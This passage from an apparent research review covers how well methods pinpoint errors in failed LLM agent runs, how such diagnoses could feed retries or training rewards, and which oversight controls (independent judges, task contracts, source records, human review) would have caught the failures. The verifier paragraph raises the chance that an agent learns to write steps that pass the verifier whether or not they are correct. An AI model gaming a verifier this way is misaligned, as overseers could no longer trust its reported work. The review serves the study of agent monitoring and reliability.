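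That score is hard to interpret because some of the labels are doubtful. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that many of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When had ended in a content-filter crash. They point out that a method could score well by blaming the web-browsing agent for a crash it didn't cause, and a correct diagnosis of the crash could count as wrong.

Low accuracy limits what targeted feedback can achieve. Let a be the chance that the diagnosis is right, c₁ the chance that the next attempt succeeds after a right diagnosis, and c₀ the chance that it succeeds after a wrong one. The chance of success on the next attempt is then

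a·c₁ + (1 − a)·c₀.

In a hypothetical example, a diagnosis is right 28% of the time, and the next attempt succeeds in 50% of cases after a right diagnosis and 20% after a wrong one. The agent would solve about 28% of the tasks it had failed. If a second attempt without a diagnosis solved 25% of them, the diagnosis would add only about 3 percentage points. Doubling the diagnosis's accuracy would raise the result to about 37%. A test of targeted feedback therefore needs to include agents that simply try again.

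Feedback that names a step just after the false assumption may still be useful, because it could lead the agent to look at the right part of the run.

### Training agents to recover

Training could teach an agent to recover from its own errors, so that it needs no extra reviewer while it works. The phone agent trained on reflection tasks and the small Llama model trained on reasoning traces, both described earlier, became better at correcting their errors. SAMULE, which Wang, Cao and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work, instead trains a separate model to write feedback for the agent that carries out the task.

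Most of the successful terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied included a recovery from an error. Training an agent only on error-free runs would exclude these examples and might teach it little about how to recover from its mistakes.

Another difficulty, Rahman and colleagues note, is that reinforcement learning for long tasks mostly rewards the final outcome. In the `cd` run, such a reward would discourage the sixteen steps in which the agent wrote the web pages as much as the step where it misread the empty output. Training can partly separate good steps from bad ones by comparing many runs, but each long run provides only one result to compare.

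A verifier that identified the wrong step could provide a more precise reward. Rahman and colleagues suggest this use for models like Scout, but their experiments use Scout only to choose among finished runs. The verifier would have to be fairly accurate. At the error rates in the table above, GPT-5.5 would penalise more than half of the clean runs if it provided the reward for bug fixing. An agent might then learn to avoid sound actions, or to write steps that pass the verifier whether or not they are correct.

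### Which controls would have reached the failures?

For each of the 95 failed runs in their study, Wang, Wen and colleagues had a model judge which kinds of control could have detected the error and reached the faulty information. The model could select several controls for the same run, and it also chose the one it considered most direct.

| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control (runs) |
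|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agents didn't use | 74% | 11 |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Rules on what agents may do | 32% | 3 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 19% | 4 |
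| Controls on how information flows | 4% | 1 |
| Saved checkpoint | 1% | 0 |

An independent judge could have seen the evidence against most errors, but it was rarely the simplest remedy. Requiring a recorded source for each stored fact was more often the simplest, mainly because many runs began with a fabrication. A harness with this rule would have rejected those fabrications before another agent could use them.

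Checkpoints come last because saving a state doesn't detect errors. Restoring an earlier state can remove an error, but something else has to detect it first.

The mix of failures in the sample affects this ranking. In a fifth of the CaptainAgent runs, a manager gave its team a garbled or substituted task, which a fixed contract could have prevented. A single agent that reads the user's request directly doesn't face that problem. No run involved a human, and almost none changed anything outside its own environment, so the figures provide little evidence about human approval or limits on dangerous actions.

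Results from the tested verifiers also suggest that 74% is optimistic for an independent judge, because that figure assumes the judge recognises the relevant evidence. The six large models tested on TRAVERSE located the first mistake in fewer than a third of long runs, and the live monitor usually recognised a failure too late. The monitor recognised more failures when it knew the task's requirements, which gives some experimental support for using a task contract.

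All the percentages in the table come from judgements that a language model made by reading records of failed runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues didn't rerun the tasks with any of the controls added, so they don't know how many failures each control would have prevented. The table also leaves out successful runs, in which the same controls might have raised false alarms.
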